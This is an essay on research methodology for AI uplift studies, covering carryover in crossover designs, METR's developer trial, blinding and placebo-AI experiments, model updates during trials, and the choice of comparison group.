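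A team can't look up how long knowledge lasts, as it could a drug's half-life. A student might forget a command by the next morning but remember for years that default passwords are worth trying. If the washout between conditions is long enough for people to forget what the AI taught them, they will also forget what they learned by themselves, and in the meantime they could pick up new skills or use chatbots at home.

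Software researchers have still tried short gaps. *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance* (2018) put 30 minutes between working with noise and working without it, while conceding that researchers usually can't know the right length beforehand. Half an hour may be plenty for the effects of noise to fade, but it would do very little to make someone forget a technique they have just understood. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) write in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* that a real washout would often require participants to unlearn the tool or technique.

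### Why not test for carryover first?

For many years, statisticians began by testing for carryover. They analysed both periods unless the test was significant, in which case they used only the first period, when there was nothing to carry over. In 1989 the statistician Peter Freeman showed that this two-stage procedure can be badly misleading.

The test usually misses carryover. It compares the groups' total scores over both periods. In the example above, the AI-first group totals 106 and the AI-second group 96, and the difference of 10 is the carryover. But each person's total includes their general ability twice, so the test loses the crossover's main advantage, which is that differences in ability cancel out. With 75 students in each group, five servers per period and the same variances as in the earlier server study, the standard error of this difference is about 7 points, so the test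 would detect the carryover only about 29% of the time. When it missed the carryover, the team would use both periods and report, on average, half the true effect.

Freeman's other objection is that a false alarm from the carryover test makes the next step unreliable. If there is no carryover and the AI has no effect, the carryover test will still be significant 5% of the time, mostly when the abler students happen to be in one group. The team then compares the groups on the first period alone, where the same imbalance distorts the result, and finds a "significant" AI effect in nearly 60% of these cases. This raises the procedure's overall false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%.

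Its confidence intervals are worse. With the 10 points of carryover in the example, the supposed 95% interval would contain the true effect only about 40% of the time. Senn complains in *Viewpoint* that researchers were still using the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. MacKenzie suggests checking counterbalancing by looking for a non-significant difference between the order groups, which is the same weak test. It can reveal a gross failure, but passing it is only weak evidence that counterbalancing worked.

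Adding a carryover term to the statistical model doesn't fix a two-period study either. The study has only four group averages, and once the model has to estimate carryover as well, its estimate of the AI's effect depends only on the first period. The team then learns about as much from running two periods as it would have from separate arms. Of 67 crossover experiments that Frattini and colleagues reviewed, only two modelled carryover, six analysed it separately and 17 merely acknowledged it. All came from papers that cited guidelines on this problem, so practice elsewhere is probably no better.

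It is better to choose the design before collecting data, as recommended in *Disadvantages*, a page of Penn State's course notes on crossover trials. The choice depends on how much carryover researchers expect. *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial* (1986) found that separate arms often become preferable only when carryover is substantial, and larger than is likely in many trials.

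The same is true of the server study if only typical error matters. With 150 students, carryover would have to reach about 7 points, or 70% of the AI's benefit, before the crossover's typical error matched that of separate arms. But at that level of carryover, the crossover's 95% interval would contain the truth only about half the time, and the team would see no sign of the problem in the data. The 1986 paper was also about treatments that relieve a chronic disease without curing it, whereas a chatbot's explanation can have a lasting effect, as a cure does.

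### METR's early-2025 trial

The best-known trial in which people repeatedly switched between working with and without AI is METR's study of software developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. AI was allowed on 136 tasks and forbidden on 110.

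When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their own times.

| Source | Estimated change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
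| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder according to the forecasts made before the coin flips. The main analysis adjusts for this:

> log(time) = α + β × (AI allowed) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

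The percentage change is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 means 19% more time.

Randomising task by task spreads gradual improvement over both conditions, as long as task order is unrelated to condition. In the study by Becker and colleagues, the developers chose the order after learning which tasks allowed AI. The researchers point out that a developer who did the no-AI tasks first, while fresh, would make AI look slower. No developer reported doing this, but the researchers couldn't rule it out.

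Developers could also carry knowledge between conditions. One learned from Cursor about an existing helper function in the project, and another used AI to work with a feature of the version-control program Git for the first time. Both could have used what they learned on later tasks without AI. This would shrink a speedup, but it is unlikely to have produced the slowdown, because developers could also apply what they learned to tasks that allowed AI.

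### Did inexperience cause the slowdown?

Many readers thought the developers hadn't learned to use the tool. Of the 16, 93% had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, suspected that AI-assisted programming has a much steeper learning curve than people expect, and that the developers in the trial were still learning. *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, an essay on the results, calls inexperience by far the strongest counterargument and credits Emmett Shear with setting it out. Shear argued that experience with chatbots doesn't transfer neatly to a tool like Cursor.

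Becker and colleagues had looked for signs of this and found few:

- Developers with and without earlier Cursor experience slowed down by similar amounts.
- Leaving out each developer's first AI-allowed tasks, up to the first eight, made little difference.
- The slowdown didn't clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of using Cursor.

The only developer initially reported to have more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI, a result that Willison and others emphasized. But a second developer, who was slower with AI, later told the team about a reporting mistake and said they'd had over 100 hours of experience before the trial. Counting both developers, the estimated speedup beyond 50 hours is roughly zero.

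Nate Rush, one of the paper's authors, added in a reply to Willison that some earlier studies had found speedups among developers who had no more experience with their tools than the developers in this trial. Inexperience alone therefore can't explain why this trial came out differently. The expert forecasters also knew that many of the developers were new to Cursor and still expected a large speedup. This shows that they didn't anticipate a steep learning curve, which isn't quite evidence against one.

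The trial was too small to settle whether developers improved with practice. Judging from the width of its confidence interval, if developers had been 30% slower in the first half of their AI-allowed tasks and only 10% slower in the second, the improvement would have been about one standard error, and the data would probably not have shown it. The results are therefore evidence against a few dozen hours of practice turning a slowdown into a large speedup, but they provide little evidence about smaller improvements or the effect of hundreds of hours. Rush agreed that some skills might take that long to develop.

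Some of that learning may be small discoveries. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes finding out after the trial that Cursor can ring a bell when a response is ready. The participant had often lost time on social media while the model worked, though less so during the trial. The estimate for this participant ranged from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup, so individual results can't show who had learned to use the tool well.

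The paper also offers explanations other than inexperience. The developers knew their large, old projects extremely well, the AI lacked much of their unwritten knowledge, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Even Willison thought their familiarity with the code stood out most. METR's follow-up later in 2025 can't separate these explanations, because the tools had also improved and many developers refused to work without them.

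### Consultants who kept no detectable knowledge

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues' *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* provides some of the most relevant evidence on how much carryover a team should expect, because the researchers tested people without AI after those people had used it. They gave consultants at the firm BCG data-science tasks that were outside their normal skills and that ChatGPT couldn't solve alone. The abstract gives a sample of 573, but the trial involved 986 consultants, and the performance results come from the 487 who submitted work.

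One group received ChatGPT with GPT-4 and 20 minutes of training in using it. The control group received 20 minutes of training in using Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources. Each consultant then attempted two of three 90-minute tasks. On a scale set by the performance of professional data scientists, the ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction.

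Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better. They compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes the wearer stronger only while it is on.

If that holds elsewhere, unequal carryover may be small in short studies, and a crossover would be safer than the worked example suggests. But the evidence is limited, because the study could have missed a real difference and only about half of the consultants submitted work. The questions also tested general knowledge of the topics, so someone could fail them and still remember the exact steps that solved a particular problem. Remembering those steps would help a great deal if the next task was similar.

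The trial also tested carryover in only one direction, by comparing people who worked without AI after using it with people who never had it. Results in a crossover also depend on how well people use the AI after struggling without it, which nobody in the control group did. And three hours with GPT-4 is a poor guide to what someone might retain from eight weeks in a laboratory with a chatbot explaining each failure.

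One effect did seem to persist after the tasks, when the ChatGPT group was worse than the control group at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve and overestimated its abilities more. In a longer study, this could affect when people chose to rely on it.

### Practice, training and separate arms

Teams have several remedies, and they solve different problems.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What remains |
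|---|---|---|
| Unscored practice | Fast early learning of the task, tool and test format | Slow learning, and carryover from the AI |
| Training to a criterion | Participants who can't operate the tool | Any skill that the criterion doesn't test |
| Separate arms | Carryover within a person | Learning within each arm, and less precision |
| Measuring the learning curve | Knowing how the AI's benefit changes with practice | Uncertainty about what happens after the study ends |

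A practice period should last until scores level off, and a pilot can show how long that takes. Participants in both arms need to practice under their own arm's conditions, and the practice tasks shouldn't share solutions with the scored ones. MacKenzie thinks a few minutes of practice can be enough to overcome the interference between two similar devices, but learning when to distrust a chatbot will surely take longer.

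Training to a criterion means that people practise until they can do something specific. In METR's trial, developers had to show that they could get Cursor to edit a file in their own project, accept the change and undo it. The training was part of a 30-minute call, and the team sent occasional tips afterwards. The criterion ensured that developers could operate Cursor, but not that they knew which tasks to give it. A harder criterion would test more of that skill, but some people would fail it. Removing them from the AI arm alone would reintroduce the selection bias of a per-protocol analysis.

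Only separate arms completely prevent carryover within a person, and they are probably worth the extra participants for most uplift studies. A crossover makes more sense when the tasks have little in common, the periods are short and the conditions are two similar AI tools.

A study can also switch groups between conditions instead of individual people. One term's class could use the AI and the next term's class go without, and another university could reverse the order. Nobody would then work in both conditions, though teachers and shared notes could still carry knowledge over. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a checklist for medical trials of this kind, recommends stating how long each period and washout lasted, whether the same people took part in each period, and how carryover was considered. Any uplift study with a crossover could usefully report the same things.

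### Today's users and practised users

Measuring the learning curve doesn't remove learning, but it shows which question a result answers. Suppose that the AI's benefit in the server study starts at 4 points and rises towards 20, and that every ten hours of practice closes half of the remaining gap:

| Hours of practice with the AI | Benefit in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 20 | 16 |
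| 40 | 19 |

A team that tests beginners for four hours will find an average benefit of about 6 points, while a team that first gives similar people 40 hours of practice will find about 19. This difference is not a failure to replicate, because the first team estimated the effect for today's users and the second estimated it for practised users.

A team can measure the learning curve by keeping separate arms and testing everyone at the start and end. Each person's ability largely cancels out of the change in their score. With 75 students per arm and five servers per test, the team could detect a change of about 9 points in the AI's benefit. The smallest detectable change would be somewhat larger if people learn at different rates. The team should randomise which servers come first, so that an easier set at the end doesn't look like learning. It also shouldn't extend the curve far beyond the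 last test, because the curve may flatten and then rise again.

Performance in the comparison condition changes with practice as well. Rush warned that developers with extensive AI experience might become worse at working without it, which would raise the measured speedup even if they worked no faster with AI. Suppose that, after a year, regular users score 60 with AI and 35 without it, while similar people who spent the year practising without AI score 42. Taking AI away from the regular users for a day gives a measured benefit of 25 points, but comparing their score with AI to that of the other group gives 18. A company worried about an outage needs the first figure, while a government that wants to know how much more capable a year of AI access makes people needs the second. Only a trial that keeps its arms separate for the whole year can estimate the second figure.

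## Blinding and the effect of expectations

People can also work differently when they know which arm they are in. A student with the chatbot may expect to succeed and keep trying for longer, while one without it may feel unfairly treated and give up. Staff and graders who know which arm each participant is in can distort the result too.

### Concealment and blinding

Clinical trialists use two safeguards that are easy to confuse. Allocation concealment hides the next assignment from whoever enrols participants. If a coordinator in the server study can see that the next place is in the AI arm, they may save it for a student who seems keen, and the arms will then differ before the work starts. Blinding keeps people from knowing who is in which arm after assignment. Researchers can conceal assignments in any trial, even if participants learn their arm immediately afterwards, but they can only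 blind people who have no way of finding out.

| Safeguard | What can happen without it | Usual name for the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing the next assignment | A coordinator steers keen students into one arm | Selection bias |
| Blinding participants | People with the AI try harder, or people without it give up | Expectancy effect |
| Blinding staff | A supervisor gives one arm more hints | Performance bias |
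| Blinding assessors | A grader gives one arm the benefit of the doubt | Detection bias |
| Blinding analysts | An analyst prefers the exclusion rule that gives the expected answer | Analysis bias |

Researchers use "double-blind" for several combinations of these, so a report is clearer if it lists who didn't know the arms.

### Hiding the model when nobody can hide the chatbot

In a drug trial, the comparison group can take an identical-looking pill with no drug in it. A chatbot has its effect through the text that people read, so they would soon notice a fake that gave no useful answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested novices on biology benchmarks, says that no placebo exists for access to a language model and that participants' expectations may have biased its estimates.

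Researchers can still hide which model people have. Two arms can use the same chat window under a neutral name, with a new model behind one and an older model behind the other. Everyone knows they have AI help, and the comparison measures what the newer model adds, but not how either group would have done without AI. The team has to match the response speeds and stop the models from naming themselves, and should ask participants at the end which model they think they had.

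Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, separated the model people used from the one they thought they were using. Each of 162 online workers used one of six GPT or Claude models after seeing a page that introduced a model from the same family. The page described the actual model for a third of the workers, a better one for another third, and a weaker one for the rest. The workers used the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

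Each step up in the real model's capability raised scores for the quality of people's work by 0.44 standard deviations, while the effect of the description was not significant. But the description did affect people's opinions of the model. Before using it, those who had read an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who had read an unflattering one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close, and how much people changed their minds was unrelated to the quality of their work.

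This is stronger evidence that descriptions bias ratings than that they don't affect performance. People's work scored an estimated 0.28 or so standard deviations higher when the model's description was inflated than when it was unflattering, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so a moderate effect is possible. The scores were also noisy. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. Hiding the model's name is therefore most clearly worthwhile when the outcome is someone's opinion of the model.

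### The Active Site procedure

Hong and colleagues couldn't blind the participants in Active Site's laboratory trial, so they tried to blind almost everyone else:

1. **Randomisation.** An independent statistician assigned participants using the NIST Randomness Beacon, a US government service that publishes random numbers. The team registered in advance which times' numbers it would use, so nobody could repeat the draw until they liked the result.
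2. **Concealment.** The statistician loaded the assignments straight into the trial database, which hid them from study staff.
3. **Coded identities.** Each participant had a secret code for submitting samples, such as "WZQZ", and a separate pseudonym for other study activities, such as "Wise Wolf".
4. **Couriers.** Two coordinators who knew the arms collected the samples. They took no part in designing the study, assessing outcomes or analysing data.
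5. **Mixing.** The team mixed samples from both arms into batches, so assessors couldn't infer the arm from when a sample arrived.
6. **Analysis.** The team wrote its analysis code before learning who was in which arm. A separate blinded committee decided who had attended enough sessions for the per-protocol analysis.

Some of these steps mattered more than others. The statistician randomised everyone in one batch, so a coordinator could not steer the next participant into a particular group. Instruments such as cell counters and DNA sequencers produced most of the measurements, so an assessor's hopes could have little effect on them. Blinding probably helped most where people had to make decisions, such as when the team lowered the virus threshold after the trial.

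The procedure couldn't protect self-reported data, including whether participants had started a task, or stop participants' expectations from changing. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with the AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. If this had discouraged the internet-only arm, the AI would have looked more useful than it was. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration throughout, which is some evidence that this didn't happen.

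### Written answers and their graders

Graders can't tell from a vial of cells whether a chatbot helped to grow it, but they may be able to tell whether one helped with a written plan. According to Hong and colleagues, most published studies of people using AI for biology have tested planning on paper or finding information. A grader who reads fifty such plans may start to recognise the chatbot's headings, tone and recurring phrases, even if the team has removed every name.

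Suspecting that an answer was written with AI can lead a grader to score it higher or lower. The grader may mistake fluent writing for expertise, or may mark the answer down because it seems artificial. Morabito and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated text lower when it was labelled as AI-generated, regardless of its quality, and relied on flawed cues to recognise AI writing.

Suppose graders score 100 plans from each arm, and the AI makes no difference to the plans' quality. The graders suspect AI use in 70 of the AI arm's plans and 20 of the control arm's, and they give each suspected plan one extra point. This raises the AI arm's average by 0.7 points and the control arm's by 0.2, so the AI falsely appears to improve plans by half a point.

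| Remedy | How it helps | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting every answer in one plain style | Removes wording and layout that give the AI away | The rewriter may correct mistakes or lose details |
| Objective scoring, such as a checklist of required facts | Leaves graders less room for judgement | Can miss whether a plan would work as a whole |
| Asking graders to guess the arm | Shows whether they could tell | Detects a problem without fixing it |
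| Calculating a blinding index | Puts the guesses on a common scale | Doesn't show whether suspicion changed any scores |

The best-known blinding index for separate arms, which the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004, is simple to calculate:

> index for one arm = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses, including "don't know"

The index is 0 if graders guess at random and 1 if they are always right. In the example, it is (70 − 30)/100 = 0.4 for the AI arm and (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6 for the other. If graders guess an arm for every answer, the average of the two indices equals the difference between the arms in the share of answers graders suspect, here 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The bias is that average multiplied by the number of points graders add to an answer they suspect. The team can calculate the index but usually doesn't know how many points suspicion adds.

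If the AI improves the plans, graders may guess "AI" whenever a plan is good and often be right, so a high index doesn't always mean that they recognized AI by its style. The team can ask graders for reasons along with their guesses, but only after scoring, because asking earlier would make them think about AI while they score. It could also have one panel guess and another score.

Objective scoring is the safest remedy when the task allows it. Otherwise, the team can have all the answers rewritten, including those from the internet-only arm, and use the index to test whether graders can still tell the arms apart. A language model could do the rewriting cheaply, but it might also correct errors. If the internet-only answers had more errors, these corrections would hide part of the AI's benefit. The team can check for this by planting errors in a few practice answers and seeing whether the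 rewriting removes them.

Grading with a language model doesn't solve the problem either. Its scores can depend on an answer's style even when the study arm is hidden, and Morabito and colleagues say it is unclear whether telling an automated grader which model produced an answer would change its scores.

### How much unblinded assessors matter in medicine

Medical researchers have tried to measure this bias, and their results seem to conflict. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) analysed 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% in the treatment's favour. If blinded assessors found that a drug multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by 0.80, unblinded ones would typically have found about 0.51.

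The MetaBLIND study (Moustgaard et al., 2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments, using 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses (pooled analyses of trials on one question). Blinding assessors made almost no difference on average to outcomes that depended on their judgement. Blinding patients or the people treating them also made little difference on average, though the estimates for patients were imprecise.

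Both findings can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded assessors within each trial, so the patients and treatment were the same. MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which may also differ in their patients, their size and how carefully staff gave the treatment. If unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits, but unblinded trials enrol patients who benefit less, the two effects can cancel out.

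The 21 trials may also be unusual, because a team that pays for two sets of assessors may already suspect bias. The average of 36% could therefore be higher than it would be in typical trials. Results also varied around that average, and some unblinded assessors rated the treatment less favorably than the blinded ones did.

Chance also explains some of the gap. The ratio of unblinded to blinded odds ratios was 0.64 in the 2012 study (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96) and 1.01 in MetaBLIND (0.86 to 1.19). A ratio of 1 means no bias, and lower values mean unblinded assessors favour the treatment. The intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so an average exaggeration of about 4% to 14% is consistent with both.

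The within-trial evidence is more relevant to an uplift study team deciding whether to blind its graders, because it isolates the effect of blinding them. Blinding graders is usually cheap compared with recruiting participants, and it matters most when graders have to use judgement. MetaBLIND also recommended that trials keep blinding as a safeguard.

### People who believed they had AI help

Blinding the graders doesn't correct for participants who work differently because they expect the AI to help. To study this effect, human-computer interaction researchers have told people that an AI was helping them when it wasn't.

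Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, ran two online experiments in which people unscrambled letters to make words. In the first, one group was told that an AI would adjust the difficulty in response to their errors, another that it would read their stress from a webcam, and a third that they would have no help. In the second, everyone worked both with and without the supposed webcam system, in a counterbalanced order. No system adjusted the puzzles in either experiment.

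In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) asked people to identify which of two letters had flashed up for a twentieth of a second, over 400 trials. In half the trials, an AI supposedly adjusted the pace using sensors on their fingers. The researchers told some participants that the AI had improved earlier users' performance, and others that it had worsened performance and raised stress.

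von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, partly modelled their experiment on the one by Kosch and colleagues. Their participants clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, which they were told had either no AI, predictive AI or AI that used signals from their body.

| Experiment | People analysed | Expectations | Performance with sham AI | Performance without |
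|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first | 255 | Higher for the error-based system only | 71.1% (errors) and 67.6% (webcam) of puzzles solved | 70.6% |
| Kosch and colleagues, second | 75 | 24.4 of 40 puzzles with the AI, 21.1 without | 61.2% solved | 60.8% |
| Kloft and colleagues | 64 (58 for performance) | Higher with the AI, whatever the description | 604 milliseconds, 90.1% correct | 611 milliseconds, 89.4% correct |
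| von Felten and colleagues | 28 | 5.6 out of 7 with either AI, 3.6 without | 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second | 5.54 |

The bits per second in the last row combine speed and accuracy.

People usually expected to do better with the sham AI, but only Kloft and colleagues reported that they did, and the evidence is weak. People were 7 milliseconds faster with the sham AI, less than a third of the 23 milliseconds they gained from the first half of the session to the second. The statistical model accounted for differences in people's speed but not in how much the sham affected them, the shortcut that Barr and colleagues warned against. The reported effect was 0.12 standard deviations of the differences between each person's two averages. With 58 people, a simple paired test on an effect of that size gives a *t* of about 0.9, which is far from significant.

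Kloft and colleagues then ran an online follow-up with 95 people, but it repeated only the part about expectations. Participants still expected to be faster with the AI, even after being told it would make them worse. One group had to show that they understood this warning, and they were less optimistic and no longer expected to get more answers right. Nobody did the letter task, so the follow-up couldn't test whether the gain in speed was real.

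In Kosch and colleagues' second experiment, people who expected a larger benefit from the AI also tended to do better with it (a correlation of 0.28). This doesn't establish that belief improved their scores. They made their predictions just before each half, so anyone who was improving with practice and had the sham AI second might both expect more from it and score higher. The more reliable randomized comparison showed a difference of 0.4 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −5 to 6.

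The mouse experiment puts a tighter limit on the effect, since its reported averages and test result suggest that a gain of more than about 4% is unlikely. Yet participants described the "predictive" mouse as smoother and faster, and none of them suspected the deception. METR's developers also wrongly thought AI had sped them up, so participants' impressions can't replace measurements of their performance.

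These experiments tested simple tasks, with at most 45 seconds for each item, so belief had little chance to affect whether people persisted after a failure, tried a harder method or came back the next day. All of these could matter in an eight-week trial. The sham systems also gave no advice. Someone who expects too much of a real chatbot may accept a wrong answer. Morabito and colleagues point out that trust affects accuracy almost by definition when a person has to decide whether to follow an AI's recommendation.

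### Is expectation a bias or part of real use?

Researchers disagree about whether to remove these effects. Paskov and colleagues found through interviews that blinding participants to AI was often infeasible. They concluded that researchers have to choose whether to treat behaviour driven by expectations as a distortion to control for or as a normal part of using AI.

Suppose a new model raises scores in the server study by 8 points more than an old one, and believing you have the new model adds another 3:

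| | Told it is the old model | Told it is the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the old model | 50 | 53 |
| Uses the new model | 58 | 61 |

If the team tells everyone the truth, it compares 50 with 61 and finds a gain of 11. If it hides the model's name, it finds a gain of about 8. The team needs to specify in the estimand which of these gains it wants to measure.

A company choosing between two models should probably use the 8-point estimate, because the other 3 points come from the new model's reputation, which may not last. Someone comparing trials from different years also has reason to remove the effect of expectations, since public enthusiasm for AI changes. A government worried about misuse has more reason to use the 11-point estimate. Real attackers know when they have a chatbot, and part of the danger is that confidence in it could lead a novice to attempt something they would never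 have tried alone.

The argument for keeping expectations in the estimate applies only to expectations that people would have outside the study. A trial can create others. Participants who guess that the researchers hope the AI will help may try to produce that result, which psychologists call a demand effect. An enthusiastic instructor or recruitment advert can have the same influence. These effects don't belong in either estimate, and they can cause two trials of the same model to give different results.

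A team can reduce the effects of expectations by using neutral instructions, equal pay and the same rewards for success in both arms. Warning people not to expect much may not work, since people remained optimistic in experiments by Kloft and colleagues. If the model's identity can't be hidden, Morabito and colleagues recommend measuring expectations and adjusting for them. In an uplift study, the team should measure expectations before people learn their arm, because being assigned the AI may change them.

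### When the participants wrote the paper

The effect of expectations is hard to rule out in the uplift experiment in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, because its five participants knew when they had AI and, as coauthors, had a stake in the result. Each tried to reproduce results from ten papers, five with a coding agent running GPT-5.4 and five without, in a random order. Across 50 sessions, working without the agent took 2.11 times as long.

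The team made sure that nobody worked on a paper they had come across while choosing papers for the study, and that participants didn't know whether earlier researchers had reproduced the social science results. The team also acknowledged that demand effects were possible and published detailed terminal logs of the sessions.

The team's hopes could have had little influence on most of the AI sessions, because in 19 of the 25 the agent did everything itself after a person had started it. There was more room for bias in the sessions without AI, where the participant decided how hard to search for a fix and when to take a break. If wanting the agent to win made those sessions 20% longer, the unbiased ratio would be about 1.76. Bias would have had to more than double their length to create the whole effect, which seems unlikely in sessions that the team was recording for publication.

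The time limit probably made the agent look less useful than it was, because five of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of those with it did. The agent probably did save these five people time, but how much is less certain than one might infer from the p-value of 0.002, which accounts only for chance. If all five authors shared the same hopes, those hopes could have lengthened every session without AI.

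The authors' opinions deserve less weight than their times. After each AI session, they recorded where the agent had been useful, and in all 25 they credited it with helping to set up the software. That may well be true, but expectations can easily change this kind of judgement.

Outsiders can search the logs for long pauses or half-hearted attempts, but they will also see which sessions used the agent. A stronger test would recruit people with no stake in the result and give a blinded assessor only the final numbers to check. These participants would still know when they had the agent, but would have less reason to want it to do well.

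## Keeping the AI system and the comparison group constant

Two teams can register the same plan and recruit similar people but still test different things if the chatbot changes halfway through one trial or the comparison group in the other gains access to a chatbot.

### What "the same treatment" means

Estimates of a treatment effect assume that everyone in an arm gets the same version of the treatment, and that one person's result doesn't depend on which arm other people are in. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. Without it, there is no single answer to how a student would have done with the AI, because that depends on which version the student got and whether their friends had it too.

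Chatbots strain both parts of the assumption. In the server study, for example:

| What happens | Effect on the estimated benefit |
|---|---|
| The provider puts a better model behind the same name | Mixes the effects of two models |
| A new filter refuses questions about passwords | Falls, though the model knows as much as before |
| The chatbot gains the ability to run code | Rises, and now includes the new tool |
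| A student with the chatbot tells a friend in the other arm what worked | Falls, because the comparison group improves |

How much a model update harms a study depends on who gets it. Paskov and colleagues point out that if people in the AI arm have different versions at the same time, the treatment is no longer consistently defined. If they all switch together, the comparison between arms can still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. Crossover studies, where each person works both with and without the AI, are more vulnerable. Suppose the old model adds 10 points, the new one adds 16, and the update happens between the two periods. People who use the AI first then gain 10 points and people who use it second gain 16, so the estimate is 13 and the difference between the groups looks like carryover.

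Providers don't always announce changes to their models. One interviewee found this out when their model began refusing more requests. A team can watch for unannounced changes by sending the same 50 prompts to the model every day and counting refusals. A jump from 5 refusals to 15 would be easy to notice. Detecting subtler changes in the quality of answers would take more prompts and some grading.

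### New models in the middle of the wet-lab trial

Active Site's laboratory trial began on 26 June 2025 with the models then available from three companies. The AI arm got OpenAI's GPT-5 on its release day, 7 August (around session 28 of 39), and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August (around session 35). The comparison between arms remained fair because both arms worked on the same dates and everyone in the AI arm got the new models at the same time.

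Comparing the tasks is harder. The RNA task opened in session 23, so GPT-5 was available for about 12 of its 17 sessions. But about half of the AI arm had grown cells successfully before GPT-5 came out. If the AI seems to help more with one of these tasks than the other, the difference in available models may be part of the reason.

Participants also chose which models to use and how much to use them. OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. Hong and colleagues report that individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The trial therefore tested the effect of having access to several models, and it can't show which of them helped.

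During *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the study. Only 11% of the 57 participants, about six people, used it. The team found no significant effect on the results, but six people are too few to rule out a sizeable one. The order of tasks gave better protection. For six of the eight benchmarks, participants always worked on the one with the fewest completed tasks, which kept progress even so that a change during the study wouldn't mainly affect one benchmark.

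### A frozen model or whatever is newest

A team can freeze one model version for the whole trial or give people each new release as it appears. Both designs are legitimate, but they estimate different effects. Suppose the old model adds 10 points, a new one adds 20, and the new one arrives for the last 12 of 39 equally weighted sessions. The average benefit is about 13 points, which is the effect of having access to the newest model available during the trial, not the effect of either model alone.

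A developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs an estimate from a study that kept the model fixed. A government that wants to know what novices could have done in the summer of 2025 has more use for an estimate from a study that let participants switch to better models, because real novices would have switched too.

Only the frozen version is straightforward to replicate later. A team that gives people the newest models in 2027 follows the same rule but tests a different treatment. It could instead repeat the original schedule, starting with the June 2025 models and adding GPT-5 in session 28, but every model in that schedule would still have to be available.

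Even to repeat a trial of a single frozen model, a later team would need:

- **The exact version identifier and dates of use.** "ChatGPT" could mean dozens of models.
- **The saved settings.** These include any hidden instructions, the degree of randomness, limits on the model's thinking time, and tools such as web search.
- **The state of the safeguards.** Active Site's participants used models without the usual safety classifiers, so a team with ordinary accounts might get more refusals and find a smaller benefit.
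- **Access to the old snapshot.** A version number is little help once the provider has switched that version off.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to report the first three, along with any differences between the model they tested and the one they released. The standard covers benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, but these requests apply equally well to both. Even a careful report can be inconsistent about such details. The wet-lab paper dates GPT-5's arrival to 7 August, the first day of the trial's seventh week, but one of its figure captions says week 5.

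Continued access to the same model is the hardest requirement because it depends on the companies that provide the models. Some of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted providers to guarantee fixed versions for a study's duration and to offer old snapshots through secure research environments. A team that uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can keep its own copy indefinitely, though that model may not be the one policymakers are worried about. Even if the model stays the same, the internet will have changed by the time a second team repeats the study, and its participants will have more experience with AI.

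### Uplift compared with what?

Researchers have as much freedom in choosing the comparison condition as in choosing the model. Suppose the AI arm in the server study averages 50 points, and the team could have compared it with any of four other groups:

| Comparison group has | Its average score | Gain with the AI | What the gain describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 22 | +28 | What the AI and internet add to people's own knowledge |
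| Internet without AI | 40 | +10 | What the AI adds to ordinary research |
| Internet and last year's model | 46 | +4 | What the new release adds |
| Internet and a human expert to consult | 58 | −8 | How the AI compares with a good adviser |

The AI arm is the same in every row, yet one team could report that the AI more than doubles people's scores and another that it is worse than asking someone who knows.

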